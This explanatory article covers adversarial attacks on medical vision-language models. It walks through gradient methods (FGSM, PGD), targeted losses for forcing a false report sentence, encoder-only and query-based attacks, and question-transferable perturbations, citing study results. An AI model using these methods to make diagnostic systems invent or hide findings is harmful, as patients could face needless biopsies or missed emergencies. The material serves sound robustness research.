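# Adversarial perturbations that cause false findings in medical vision-language models

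## What is a medical vision-language model, and what counts as an induced false finding?

A medical vision-language model takes a medical image, usually with a written question or instruction, and produces text about it. The image may be a chest X-ray, a CT scan, a slide of stained tissue or a photograph of a rash, and the text may be a single word or a full draft report. The name also covers simpler models that only match an image to text labels. All of these models use neural networks, and a person can alter the output of a neural network that processes images by computing a suitable change to the pixels, often one too small to notice. On a medical image, the altered output may describe a tumour that the patient does not have, or omit one that the patient does have.

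### How the models work

Models that write text mostly share one design, with three parts. The vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers (features), roughly one list for each small patch of the picture. The projector, usually a small network, converts those lists into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model, of the same kind as the one behind a text chatbot, then takes the converted features and the user's question as a single sequence and writes an answer. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, condense this into one line:

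$$y = L(M(f(I)),\, T)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $T$ the user's text, $f$ the encoder, $M$ the projector, $L$ the language model and $y$ the answer. The image appears only inside $f$, so the language model gets information about the scan only from the encoder's output. If a change to the pixels distorts that output, the language model has no other copy of the scan with which to correct it.

Google's MedGemma 1.5 is a medical model whose weights anyone can download. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Google Research and Google DeepMind, 2026) gives the encoder's image size as 896 by 896 pixels and the length of 85 CT slices as 21,760 input tokens. That is 256 tokens per slice, so the language model receives about 800,000 pixels as 256 lists of numbers.

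The language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. In a chest X-ray report generator of the kind *CWCD* (2026) covers, each choice depends on the image features and the words already written, so an early false phrase becomes part of the input for the rest of the report.

The simpler type pairs an image encoder with a text encoder and does not generate text. Razzaq, Taj and Iqbal (2026), in *Multimodal AI in Healthcare*, call it contrastive, and many researchers call it CLIP-style, after the general-purpose model that made it popular. The encoders turn images and text into numbers, and training moves the numbers for an image closer to those for its own caption and away from those for other captions. A user then supplies candidate labels, such as "pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall) and "no pneumothorax", and the model picks the one with the highest similarity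 score. It needs no labelled training examples for each new disease, but it cannot name anything missing from the user's list.

The two types overlap in practice. Google Research and Google DeepMind's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes how MedSigLIP, the encoder inside MedGemma, also works alone as a classifier of this kind.

These models have three main uses. One is answering questions about an image. For example, when given a photograph of a skin lesion and asked for the most likely condition, MedGemma answered basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer that the dermatologist also suspected. Another is assigning labels, such as whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lung. The most ambitious is drafting the report that a radiologist would otherwise write from scratch.

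### Perturbation, budget and access

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to alter a model's output without changing the image's medical content. The attacker adds a pattern $\delta$ to the image $I$ and keeps the question fixed. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong answer the attacker chose in advance, such as reporting a nodule in a healthy lung.

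The perturbation budget, written epsilon ($\epsilon$), limits the size of the change. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, give the most common form:

$$\|x_{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

No pixel of the altered image $x_{adv}$ may differ from the same pixel of the original $x$ by more than epsilon. Ordinary digital images store brightness in 256 steps, from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and researchers usually state epsilon as a fraction of that range. If epsilon is 8/255, a mid-grey pixel with the value 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. Few people would notice a change of that size, which is at most about 3% of the range. But the limit applies to each pixel separately, so all of the roughly 800,000 pixels in an 896 by 896 image can change at once, each getting lighter or darker as the attacker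 has calculated.

The physical change represented by eight grey steps depends on how the scan is converted to an image. CT scanners measure density in Hounsfield units, a scale on which water is 0 and air about −1000, and software has to map that wide range to 256 steps. MedGemma 1.5 does so three times, once for each colour channel of the encoder's input image. The red channel spans −1024 to 1024 units, the green −135 to 215, and the blue only 0 to 80, a range that brings out faint differences in brain tissue and fresh bleeding. Eight steps are therefore about 64 units in red, 11 in green and 2.5 in blue. An attacker who alters the stored scan, before the conversion, cannot change the channels independently. A shift of 2.5 units changes the blue value by eight steps and the red value by less than one. Two CT studies that both state a budget of 8/255 may thus allow quite different changes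 to the scan.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's weights and gradients. A gradient measures how the output would shift if each pixel changed slightly. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also includes knowledge of the training data in its definition, and explains that studying such a well-informed attacker tests a system against the worst case. Full access to weights and gradients is a plausible assumption for a model like MedGemma, whose weights are public.

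A black-box attack does not use the target model's weights. The attacker either sends the target many images and learns from its answers, or computes the perturbation on another, openly available model and relies on it also working on the target. Zhang and colleagues study the strictest version, in which the attacker never queries the target.

Many real situations would fall between white-box and black-box, and NIST calls these gray-box. For example, a company might retrain the language part of an open model without changing the encoder, and keep the result secret. Google did this kind of retraining publicly when it developed MedGemma 1.5. It kept the encoder frozen, so anyone who has the first version's encoder also has the second's.

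### Fabricated and missed findings

In this subject, the radiology term "finding" means an abnormality. A fabricated finding is one that the model reports but the patient's image does not show. A missed finding is one that the image shows but the model omits or denies.

A model might draft "8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe" for a CT scan of healthy lungs. If the doctor acts on the draft, the patient faces unnecessary scans and perhaps a biopsy, which is invasive and carries its own risks. A model might also draft "the lungs are clear" for a chest X-ray that shows a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on the heart and lungs. The resulting delay in treatment can kill the patient. In *No Evidence of Disease*, Irshad, Kim and Kim (2026) describe the same two dangers for chest CT reports, unnecessary biopsies and missed diagnoses.

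How much an error matters depends on the finding. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026), a method for scoring machine-written chest X-ray reports, weights errors on a scale developed with cardiothoracic radiologists. An urgent finding such as a tension pneumothorax has a weight of 1. A non-urgent finding that changes the patient's care, such as a nodule, has 0.5. Minor findings have 0.25, and changes that are normal for the patient's age have 0. A finding's grade can also change with context. For example, calcium in the wall of the aorta is unremarkable at age 75 but may call for action at 25.

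Their formula subtracts as many points for a fabricated finding as a draft loses by missing one of the same grade. That is reasonable for a score, though the two errors have different consequences for patients. The method also has a separate category for real findings with a wrong detail, and it treats naming the wrong lung as a serious mistake. That mistake is both a fabricated and a missed finding, since the draft places disease in the healthy lung and omits it from the diseased one.

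### Errors that need no attacker

Medical vision-language models also miss findings and fabricate them, which is usually called hallucination, on unaltered images. In *MedVH*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested eight models of the GPT-4V generation on unaltered images, mainly chest X-rays. When a model wrote a report, they measured the share of diseases named in it that the image did not show. Across their tasks, models with extra training on medical data did well on standard questions but hallucinated more than general-purpose models.

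An evaluation by MedGemma's developers gives a sense of how often such errors matter. A chest radiologist compared the model's drafts with the original radiologists' reports for 306 cases and judged that 81% would have led to the same clinical decision or a better one, and the rest to a worse one. The radiologist was the only reviewer and knew which reports the model had written. In one published example, MedGemma described "a possible nodule in the right upper lobe" on an unaltered X-ray, while the radiologist's reading was "multiple right lung nodules, highly suspicious for metastases".

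An induced false finding is one that the model reports for the perturbed image but not for the original. A false sentence about a perturbed image is weak evidence on its own that the perturbation caused it, because the model might have written the same sentence about the original. If the model already made a different error on the original, only the new error counts as induced.

Zhang and colleagues formally define an attack as successful if the model's output on the perturbed image differs from its output on the clean one. Read literally, this would count a change from "no effusion" to "no fluid around the lungs", though any doctor would take the two as the same. A medical experiment therefore has to compare the findings, not just the text.

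Many models choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same unaltered scan can disagree. Google Research and Google DeepMind tested MedGemma 1.5 at a setting that removes this randomness, and they noted that changes in the prompt's wording sometimes had a significant effect on its scores. An experimenter who lets either the randomness or the prompt vary cannot attribute a changed diagnosis to the pixels.

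### Why the medical content must stay the same

An adversarial perturbation, by definition, does not change what the image medically shows. *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, a 2018 study, concerned neural networks that do make such changes, by adding signs of cancer to a breast X-ray or removing them. If an added mass is convincing, the image now does show a mass. A model that reports it has described the image correctly, and a radiologist would probably report it too. The fault is in the forged image, and improving the model would not fix it. After an adversarial perturbation, the image still supports the original reading and a clinician would still give it, so the change in the model's output can be attributed to a defect in the model.

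It can be hard to establish what a medical image truly shows. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that even specialist radiologists disagree on well-defined tasks, and that an attacker could exploit this by perturbing only borderline images, where experts would struggle to detect the interference. This disagreement also makes an induced false finding harder to define. If half of a panel sees a nodule and half does not, a model that switches from "no nodule" to "nodule" has not clearly become wrong. Clear-cut images therefore give the best evidence of an induced error, although Finlayson and colleagues note that machine help is probably most useful on borderline ones.

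The budget is an imperfect proxy for unchanged content. On a chest X-ray, a shift of eight grey levels is very unlikely to create or erase a visible tumour. But on a brain CT scan, where the diagnosis can depend on faint differences in density, a small shift applied evenly across one region might change what a radiologist would conclude. A low epsilon makes it likely that the content is unchanged, but only a new reading of the perturbed image by someone qualified can confirm it.

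### From wrong labels to false descriptions

Researchers had shown by 2014 that tiny computed changes to everyday photographs could fool neural networks. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues demonstrated similar attacks on classifiers for eye, chest and skin images. According to Ma and colleagues, Paschali and colleagues reduced the accuracy of medical image classifiers from above 87% to almost zero that same year. Ma's group reported in 2019 that fooling medical classifiers took smaller perturbations than fooling classifiers of ordinary photographs.

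All these systems chose from a fixed list of labels. A classifier that sorts X-rays into "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" can be wrong about a given image in only one way. Work on models that write text came later, as *VSF-Med* (2025), a scheme for scoring the weaknesses of medical vision-language models, describes in its survey of earlier attacks. These models can make any error that can be written in a radiology report. Given a perturbed scan, a model might describe a lesion with a size, a location and a comparison with last year's scan, all of them false, or write a normal-looking report that omits an urgent finding. Unlike a wrong label, a false description comes with supporting detail in the phrasing that doctors expect from a colleague.

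## How can a change too small to see alter what the model reports?

A vision encoder computes its features from all the pixels in an image. Changes too small to see in any one pixel can therefore add up to a large shift in the output, if someone has calculated whether to raise or lower each pixel's value.

### Why small changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, the simplest kind of image model. It multiplies each pixel's brightness $x_i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a fixed weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

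$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

Suppose a positive score $s$ means "pneumothorax" and a negative score means "no pneumothorax". The X-ray is 224 by 224 pixels, so $n$ is 50,176. Some weights are 0.001 and the rest are −0.001, so no single pixel affects the score much.

An attacker with a budget of 2/255 brightens each pixel with a positive weight by two grey steps and darkens each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each pixel then raises the score by 0.001 × 2/255, or about 0.0000078. Together, the 50,176 pixels raise it by about 0.39.

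Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets lighter or darker, most of the effects cancel out, and the remainder grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. That square root is 224, so the score typically shifts by 224 × 0.0000078, or about 0.0018. The calculated change shifts the score 224 times as much. To match it, the noise would have to move every pixel by 448 grey steps, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

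If the classifier turns its score into a probability with the usual logistic formula, a shift of 0.39 raises a 45% probability of pneumothorax to 55%, so the label would change only for a borderline image. At 8/255 the shift is 1.57, which raises a 20% probability to 55%.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general argument. If an attacker can change each of $n$ pixels by up to $\epsilon$, and the model's weights have average size $m$, the score can shift by up to $\epsilon m n$. For a fixed $\epsilon$ and $m$, this shift grows with the number of pixels. A model with more pixels would probably give each one a smaller weight. But even if the weights shrink just enough to keep the effect of random noise constant, going from 224 to 896 pixels a side makes the attacker's shift four times as large.

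They also tested whether training on random noise protects a network against such changes. A network trained in the normal way to read handwritten digits misread 89.4% of perturbed images. After training on images with random noise of the same size, it still misread 86.2%. A model that reads grainy scans well may therefore have almost no protection against a calculated change.

The effect of a small change also depends on how close the image lies to the model's dividing line. For a linear classifier, the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the length of the shortest change that brings an image to the line as $|w^\top x| / \|w\|$, the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. For the X-ray above, with a score of −0.2, this is about one grey step per pixel. The change counts as adversarial only if the changed image is still on the correct side of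 the true dividing line, the one a perfect reader would draw. An X-ray that looks clearly healthy to a radiologist can lie only one grey step per pixel from the model's line.

Real vision encoders are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors conjectured that they behave almost linearly near any given image, so that the sum above would describe them fairly well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this with a method that finds every point where a network's response changes slope along a straight line between two images. The slope changed repeatedly even within a small perturbation, and more often in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The linear example explains how tiny changes can accumulate, but it does not fully explain why trained networks are so easy to fool.

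### Faint patterns that really do predict disease

Another part of the explanation is what the networks learn. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) studied what they call nonrobust features, which are patterns that help a network classify medical images but that people cannot interpret and small perturbations destroy.

Their experiment used five collections of small images: tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, breast ultrasound and CT slices of organs. For each collection, they trained an ordinary classifier and kept the training images it classified correctly. They picked a random class for each image, computed a perturbation of at most 4/255 that made the classifier choose that class, and relabelled the perturbed image with that class. To a specialist, the resulting set would look like the original images with meaningless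 labels, because only the faint pattern added by the perturbation still matched the labels.

They trained a new network from scratch on this mislabelled set and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels. If the faint patterns had been quirks of the first classifier, the new network should have done no better than guessing. On tissue slides it reached 59% balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes), where guessing would give 11%. On chest X-rays with and without pneumonia it reached 82%, where guessing would give 50%.

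The patterns are thus real signals of disease, or at least of something that goes along with disease in these collections, and ordinary training rewards a network for using them. An attacker can rewrite them while barely changing the anatomy that a doctor looks at. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the accuracy of the ordinary classifiers fell almost to zero. Networks trained to resist perturbations kept between 57% and 74%, but were less accurate on clean images, scoring 76% instead of 89% on tissue slides and 73% instead of 83% on retinal scans.

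These images measured only 32 by 32 pixels. In the linear example, a calculated change to an image of that size would have a 32-fold advantage over random noise, rather than a 224-fold one. The classifiers still failed completely, which suggests that the learned patterns matter as much as the number of pixels. The networks were plain classifiers with an older, convolutional design. Mouton and colleagues expect the same result at higher resolution and in the newer transformer design that most vision-language models use, but they have not verified this. The experiment also shows that one network can learn from patterns that belonged to another, which helps explain why a perturbation computed on one model sometimes works on a different one.

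### Computing the perturbation

An attacker rarely knows in advance which patterns a network relies on, but can find out from the gradient of the model's loss. The loss is a number that is large when the model's output is far from a given answer.

The quickest method takes a single step. Goodfellow and his co-authors called it the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{I}\, \mathcal{L}\right)$$

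Each pixel moves by the maximum allowed amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. This is the most damaging change possible within that limit for a linear classifier, but a real network's gradient changes as the pixels move, so a direction that was right at first may be wrong after a few grey levels.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of a network's resistance. In the notation used so far, each step is

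$$I^{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(I^{k} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{I}\, \mathcal{L}(I^{k})\right)\right)$$

Here $I^k$ is the image after $k$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips every pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. With a budget of 8 grey steps and a step size of 2, a pixel that starts at 128 goes to 130, 132, 134 and 136 if the gradient keeps pointing upwards. The next step would take it to 138, but clipping returns it to 136. If the gradient then reverses, the pixel can move back down. The attacker also keeps every value between 0 and 255 and rounds to whole grey steps when saving the result as an ordinary image, so a budget of 1/255 leaves each pixel three possible values.

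PGD can miss the worst perturbation if its steps never reach the region that contains it. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images of digits and everyday objects. The resulting perturbations differed widely, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. For classifiers, this is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the worst that an attacker with gradients can do. It also means that a vulnerable image has many harmful perturbations, so a hospital cannot protect itself by looking for one particular pattern.

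### Choosing the words

With a classifier, the attacker raises or lowers the score of a label. A model that writes text has no fixed labels, so the attacker works with the probability of a whole sentence. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, use the same loss with which developers train these models:

$$\mathcal{L}(I, T, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P\left(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, I,\, T\right)$$

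The sentence $y$ consists of the words or word pieces $y_1$ to $y_n$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for those before $y_t$. Each term in the loss is small if the model gives the next word a high probability, given the image $I$, the user's text $T$ and the words so far. A sentence that the model would almost certainly write has a loss near zero.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker takes the correct answer and uses PGD to raise its loss:

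$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(I+\delta,\, T,\, y_{\text{true}})$$

In a targeted attack, the attacker writes the false sentence and lowers its loss, which turns the plus sign in the PGD step into a minus:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(I+\delta,\, T,\, y_{\text{false}})$$

An attacker could set $y_{\text{false}}$ to "There is an 8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe" to fabricate a finding, or to "The lungs are clear" to hide a collapsed lung.

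While computing the perturbation, the attacker feeds the model the earlier words of the false sentence, so the model only has to assign a high probability to the next word. When a doctor later uses the model, it must generate every word itself, and one wrong word near the beginning can change the rest of the sentence. If the attacker gets the total loss below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), every word of the false sentence has a probability above one half, so a model that always picks the most likely word will write the sentence exactly.

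Making the model produce particular words takes much more computation than making its answer worse. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) attacked OpenFlamingo, an openly available general-purpose model, on 100 everyday photographs. They used a budget of 1/255 and a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They scored the model's captions by how similar they were to captions people wrote. On a larger sample of unaltered photographs, the model scored 84, and captions that belonged to other photographs scored about 3.

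| Steps | Caption score after an untargeted attack | Share of images on which the model wrote the chosen caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.6 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83% |

Longer sentences were harder to force. With 500 steps and a budget of 1/255, the model wrote "Please reset your password" for 52% of photographs but a sentence about side effects after vaccination for only 4%. At 4/255, the rates rose to 100% and 84%. This suggests that a complete false radiology report would be hard to force. However, an attacker may need to force only a false opening sentence, since the model would probably write the rest of the report to match.

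A larger perturbation budget makes the output of an untargeted attack more wrong, but not necessarily more believable. At 1/255, OpenFlamingo described a herd of grazing horses, in a fluent and specific sentence, as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket. At 4/255, some of its captions were nonsense, such as "spider web" repeated over and over.

In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) ran PGD on models that answer questions about CT, MRI, X-ray, ultrasound and four other kinds of image. They had first trained openly available general-purpose models on about 71,000 medical questions. These models answered about 95% of questions correctly on unaltered images and about 25% on perturbed ones. The researchers judged an attack by whether it changed the final answer extracted from the model's text, so that rewording alone did not count as an error.

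### Attacking the encoder alone

Running PGD through the whole model means computing gradients through a language model with billions of weights at every step. An attacker can avoid this by working on the vision encoder only. Zhang and colleagues write the untargeted version as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} d\left(f(I+\delta),\, f(I)\right)$$

where $f$ is the encoder and $d$ measures how different two sets of features are, for example by the angle between them. The attacker pushes the features as far as possible from those of the original scan, and needs neither the user's question nor the model's answer. The drawback is a lack of control over the result. The report may gain a finding, lose one or become nonsense.

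To get a particular error, the attacker can pull the features towards a target instead. The target might be another patient's scan $I'$ that does show the disease:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} d\left(f(I+\delta),\, f(I')\right)$$

With a CLIP-style encoder, the target can also be a sentence, because the encoder represents images and text in the same vector space. *Medusa* (2025) uses this to attack medical systems that look up reference material before they answer. It moves the features of the patient's image towards a false text the attacker chose, so the language model can receive material about the wrong disease along with the altered features.

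Such an attack changes the text because the language model gets all its information about the scan from the encoder's output. If a healthy scan had exactly the same features as a scan with a tumour, the model would give the same answers about both. No attack achieves a perfect match, but the closer it gets, the more the language model responds as if the tumour were there.

Experiments by Malik and colleagues support the view that the weakness is mainly in the encoder. They trained the projector and language model of LLaVA, an open general-purpose model, on perturbed images so that these parts could learn to compensate. With the ordinary encoder, this training made the model worse on both clean and perturbed images. The same training helped when they started from an encoder that already resisted perturbations. If the fragility had arisen in the language model, training the language model should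 have reduced it.

According to Zhang and colleagues, an attack on the encoder changes the text only if the perturbation alters the encoder's features and the altered features then affect the projector and the language model. The first condition is met automatically if the attacker has the encoder that the target model uses, but is uncertain otherwise.

Their measurements show why distorting the image features may not change the report. They compared the fifth of image patches that mattered most to a CLIP encoder with the fifth that mattered most to LLaVA when it wrote its answer. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.11, which is what two random choices of a fifth of the patches would give. LLaVA also kept most of its description when they blanked out patches at random. An attack that concentrates on patches the language model mostly ignores can therefore distort the features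 a great deal without changing the report. This could easily happen on a chest X-ray, where a nodule may take up only a few patches.

Zhang and colleagues concentrate the change on the regions that match a written description of the image. They define epsilon as the average change per pixel, so the same value allows larger changes in those regions than the usual per-pixel limit does.

### Estimating the gradient by asking

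An attacker without the model's weights cannot compute a gradient but may be able to estimate one. The basic method is to add a faint random pattern $u$ to the image, subtract the same pattern from another copy, send both to the model and compare the losses. If adding the pattern gives the higher loss, the gradient points partly along $u$. Averaging over $q$ random patterns gives an estimate:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} \frac{\mathcal{L}(I+\sigma u_j) - \mathcal{L}(I-\sigma u_j)}{2\sigma}\, u_j$$

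The number $\sigma$ sets the strength of the test patterns. The attacker then takes a PGD step with $\hat{g}$ in place of the true gradient. Researchers call this zero-order optimisation because it uses only the values of the loss, not its gradient.

Each step takes $2q$ queries, and in an image with 50,176 pixels one random pattern provides very little information about the gradient. Attackers therefore restrict the patterns. If they choose values on a coarse 28 by 28 grid and blend smoothly between them, they have only 784 numbers to determine, 64 times fewer. The resulting perturbation consists of soft patches of light and dark rather than fine grain.

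*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* applies such a low-frequency restriction to two sizes of MedGemma and a general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL. The attack needs the model's scores for the next word, which for a multiple-choice question show how strongly the model favours each option. It changed the answer on more than 40% of the questions the models had first answered correctly, on radiology, pathology and electrocardiogram images. It worked better on colour images than when it could change only brightness, because colour gives an attacker more numbers to adjust. A free-text report would be harder to control than a multiple-choice answer, which a small shift in the scores can be enough to change. A service that returns only finished text also reveals much less to an attacker than one that returns scores.

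### One image, many questions

An attacker who alters a scan in a hospital archive usually does not know what the doctor will later ask about it. This is an obstacle because the loss depends on the question $T$. PGD finds a perturbation that makes the false answer likely after one particular question. The same perturbation may not work after another question, because the language model then draws on other patches and weighs them differently.

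Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, measured how often a perturbation still works when the question changes. They tried to make OpenFlamingo reply "unknown" to every question about a photograph, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and counted only exact matches as successes. A perturbation computed for one question succeeded in 22% of cases across varied questions. Computing it for ten questions at once, by adding up their losses, raised this to 62%. Using more than ten helped little more.

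Their own method, CroPA, makes the questions harder during the computation. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, and CroPA adds a shift $\tau$ to those of the question:

$$\min_{\delta}\, \max_{\tau}\; \mathcal{L}(I+\delta,\, T+\tau,\, y_{\text{false}})$$

The attacker adjusts the image perturbation $\delta$ to make the false answer more likely and the question perturbation $\tau$ to make it less likely. The attacker updates $\delta$ at every step but $\tau$ only once every few steps, then discards $\tau$ and keeps the perturbed image. The shifted questions need not correspond to anything a person could type, so they cover possibilities that no list of real questions would. CroPA raised the success rate to 74%, and *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) reproduced the work and confirmed its main claims.

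The average combines very different success rates across tasks. CroPA succeeded 98% of the time on questions about the content of a particular photograph, but only 34% of the time on requests to describe the photograph. Drafting a radiology report is more like describing a photograph. However, a report generator often uses a fixed built-in instruction, and an attacker who knows it does not need a perturbation that works for many questions.

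The perturbations were also specific to their images. When Luo and colleagues applied one to a different photograph and asked different questions, the success rate was close to zero. *CroPA++*, a later extension, lists this among the method's practical limits, along with heavy computation and dependence on the starting point. An attacker would have to compute a new perturbation for each patient's scan.

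*SPARTA* (Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) brought the approach to medical models. Like CroPA, it optimises the image against question text that can itself change during the computation, but it perturbs the image in the frequency domain. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, in which slow waves carry the broad shading and fast ones carry edges and fine texture. A mathematical transform turns the pixels into the strengths of these waves, and its inverse turns them back into pixels. Altering the strength of one wave makes a small change across a whole region, or even the whole image, in a pattern that would be awkward to build pixel by pixel.

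*On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) reports that earlier research found a change harder to see when it is confined to an image's fast waves, or high frequencies, and that attention to frequency helps perturbations carry over between models. In *On Frequency Domain Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation* (2025), Hanif, Naseer and colleagues had already altered slow, medium and fast waves in 3D scans to mislead models that outline organs and lesions. They reported high success with less computation than attacks on pixels.

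On three medical models and four sets of medical questions, SPARTA succeeded in 67% of cases on average, compared with 62% for the baseline attack. The baseline's success rate matters more for a hospital than this modest gain, because an attacker without the newest method would still have changed more than half of the answers, across questions with different wording.

Forcing the same reply to every question is of limited use for producing a false diagnosis. If the reply is always "yes", the model will confirm a nodule when the doctor asks about one, but will also confirm that the lungs are clear. A convincing fabrication requires "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. Pulling the encoder's features towards those of a scan with a nodule works better, because the model then answers both questions from the same altered features. The perturbation has to bring the features close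 enough to those of the nodule scan without exceeding the budget, and has to do so in the patches the language model relies on.

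## Can a perturbed scan make a radiology model invent or omit a finding?

Yes. Researchers have made models leave nodules out of chest CT reports and add nodules that the scans did not show. They have also made a reporting system describe pneumonia from normal chest X-rays. The experiments differ in whether the attacker could change anything besides the scan and whether the attacker aimed for a specific error or accepted any error.

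### Nodules added to and removed from CT reports

Irshad and colleagues attacked two leading models that write reports from three-dimensional chest CT scans, using scans from the public RadGenome dataset. Their definition of an adversarial report, which they call Clinically Risky Adversarial Report Generation, covers clinically realistic changes that put the patient at risk, such as omitting or fabricating a nodule or lesion. It excludes simple rewording, as well as nonsense that any radiologist would discard.

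Their attack is targeted, and it alters the CT volume and the text prompt together. In the notation used so far, with $V$ for the volume, an attack of this general kind solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,\; \tau} \mathcal{L}(V+\delta,\, T+\tau,\, y_{\text{risky}})$$

where $y_{\text{risky}}$ is the dangerous report the attacker wants. Unlike the shifted questions in CroPA, which the attacker discards, the text change here helps the attacker and stays in the prompt.

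The attack made the models omit high-risk findings and fabricate others. Irshad and colleagues believe theirs is the first experiment to show that an attacker can cause such errors in leading CT report generators.

Changing both the scan and the instruction lets an attacker reach a loss at least as low as changing the scan alone, so the success of a joint attack is an upper limit on what the scan alone could achieve. In a hospital, someone who tampers with a stored scan would usually be unable to edit the instruction built into the reporting software. *Medusa*, which describes an attack on systems that look up reference material, likewise assumes that the service provider fixes the built-in prompt and that the attacker can alter only what a user submits.

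Perturbed text alone can lead a model to a wrong diagnosis. *When Background Matters* (2026) includes examples of this for several models, among them GPT-5 and a medical version of Llama. How much the scan matters also depends on what the text contains. *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* studies a simpler system, a classifier that receives a chest X-ray with its written report and labels the case normal or abnormal. The classifier's accuracy stayed high under moderate image perturbations, computed in a single step with the fast gradient sign method, and fell significantly only under large ones. One of the large perturbations changes pixels by up to 0.2 of the brightness range, or 51 grey levels.

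That classifier had a written description of the chest as well as the altered image. A report generator prompted only to write a report has no such description, so it should be easier to mislead through the scan. The single-step method is also weak, and PGD might have harmed the classifier more.

A CT volume gives an attacker many more values to change than an X-ray does. CT slices are normally 512 by 512 pixels, so an 85-slice scan holds about 22 million values. Under the assumptions of the linear example, a calculated change to this scan would have about 4,700 times the effect of random noise, compared with 224 times for the small X-ray. Real report generators are not linear, and software often shrinks the volume before encoding it, which removes part of this advantage.

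### A chest X-ray that became COVID-19

Zhang and colleagues tested their Grounding-Driven Attack on GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model whose weights are not public. The diagnostic task used 100 chest X-rays, split evenly among four categories: normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity (any other abnormal white area in the lungs). The researchers computed the perturbations on an openly available CLIP encoder, without querying GPT-4.1. The attack was untargeted, meaning it did not aim for a particular disease.

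GPT-4.1 was prompted to act as a radiologist, pick one of the four categories, rate its confidence and describe the findings. It picked the wrong category for 61% of the perturbed X-rays. The case study gives no error rate for the same X-rays before perturbation, so GPT-4.1 may have made some of these errors anyway. Random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time, so GPT-4.1 was still getting some information from the perturbed images.

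The 61% also combines errors that differ greatly in seriousness. A model that labels a normal chest COVID-19 invents a disease, and one that labels viral pneumonia normal misses a disease. Confusing lung opacity with COVID-19 is less serious, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart anyway.

Their worked example is of this last kind. On the original X-ray, GPT-4.1 diagnosed lung opacity with high confidence. It described patchy opacities in both lungs that suggested consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces. On the perturbed X-ray, it diagnosed COVID-19, also with high confidence. It described ground-glass opacities, a faint haze through which the vessels remain visible, mainly in the outer and lower lungs, and reported no focal consolidation. If the first description was right, the second includes a fabricated finding and omits a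 real one. Zhang and colleagues point out that a patient could be isolated needlessly or given antiviral drugs while treatment for the real condition is delayed.

The pixels probably contributed less to the invented detail than it seems. The prompt listed typical signs for each category, and for COVID-19 it named ground-glass opacities and infiltrates in the periphery of both lungs. The false description repeats nearly all of this. The required format also put the diagnosis before the findings, so GPT-4.1 had already written "COVID-19" before it described the lungs. The perturbation may only have changed which of two similar labels the model chose, after which the model described the typical signs of that label. Asking for the findings first would be a simple way to test this.

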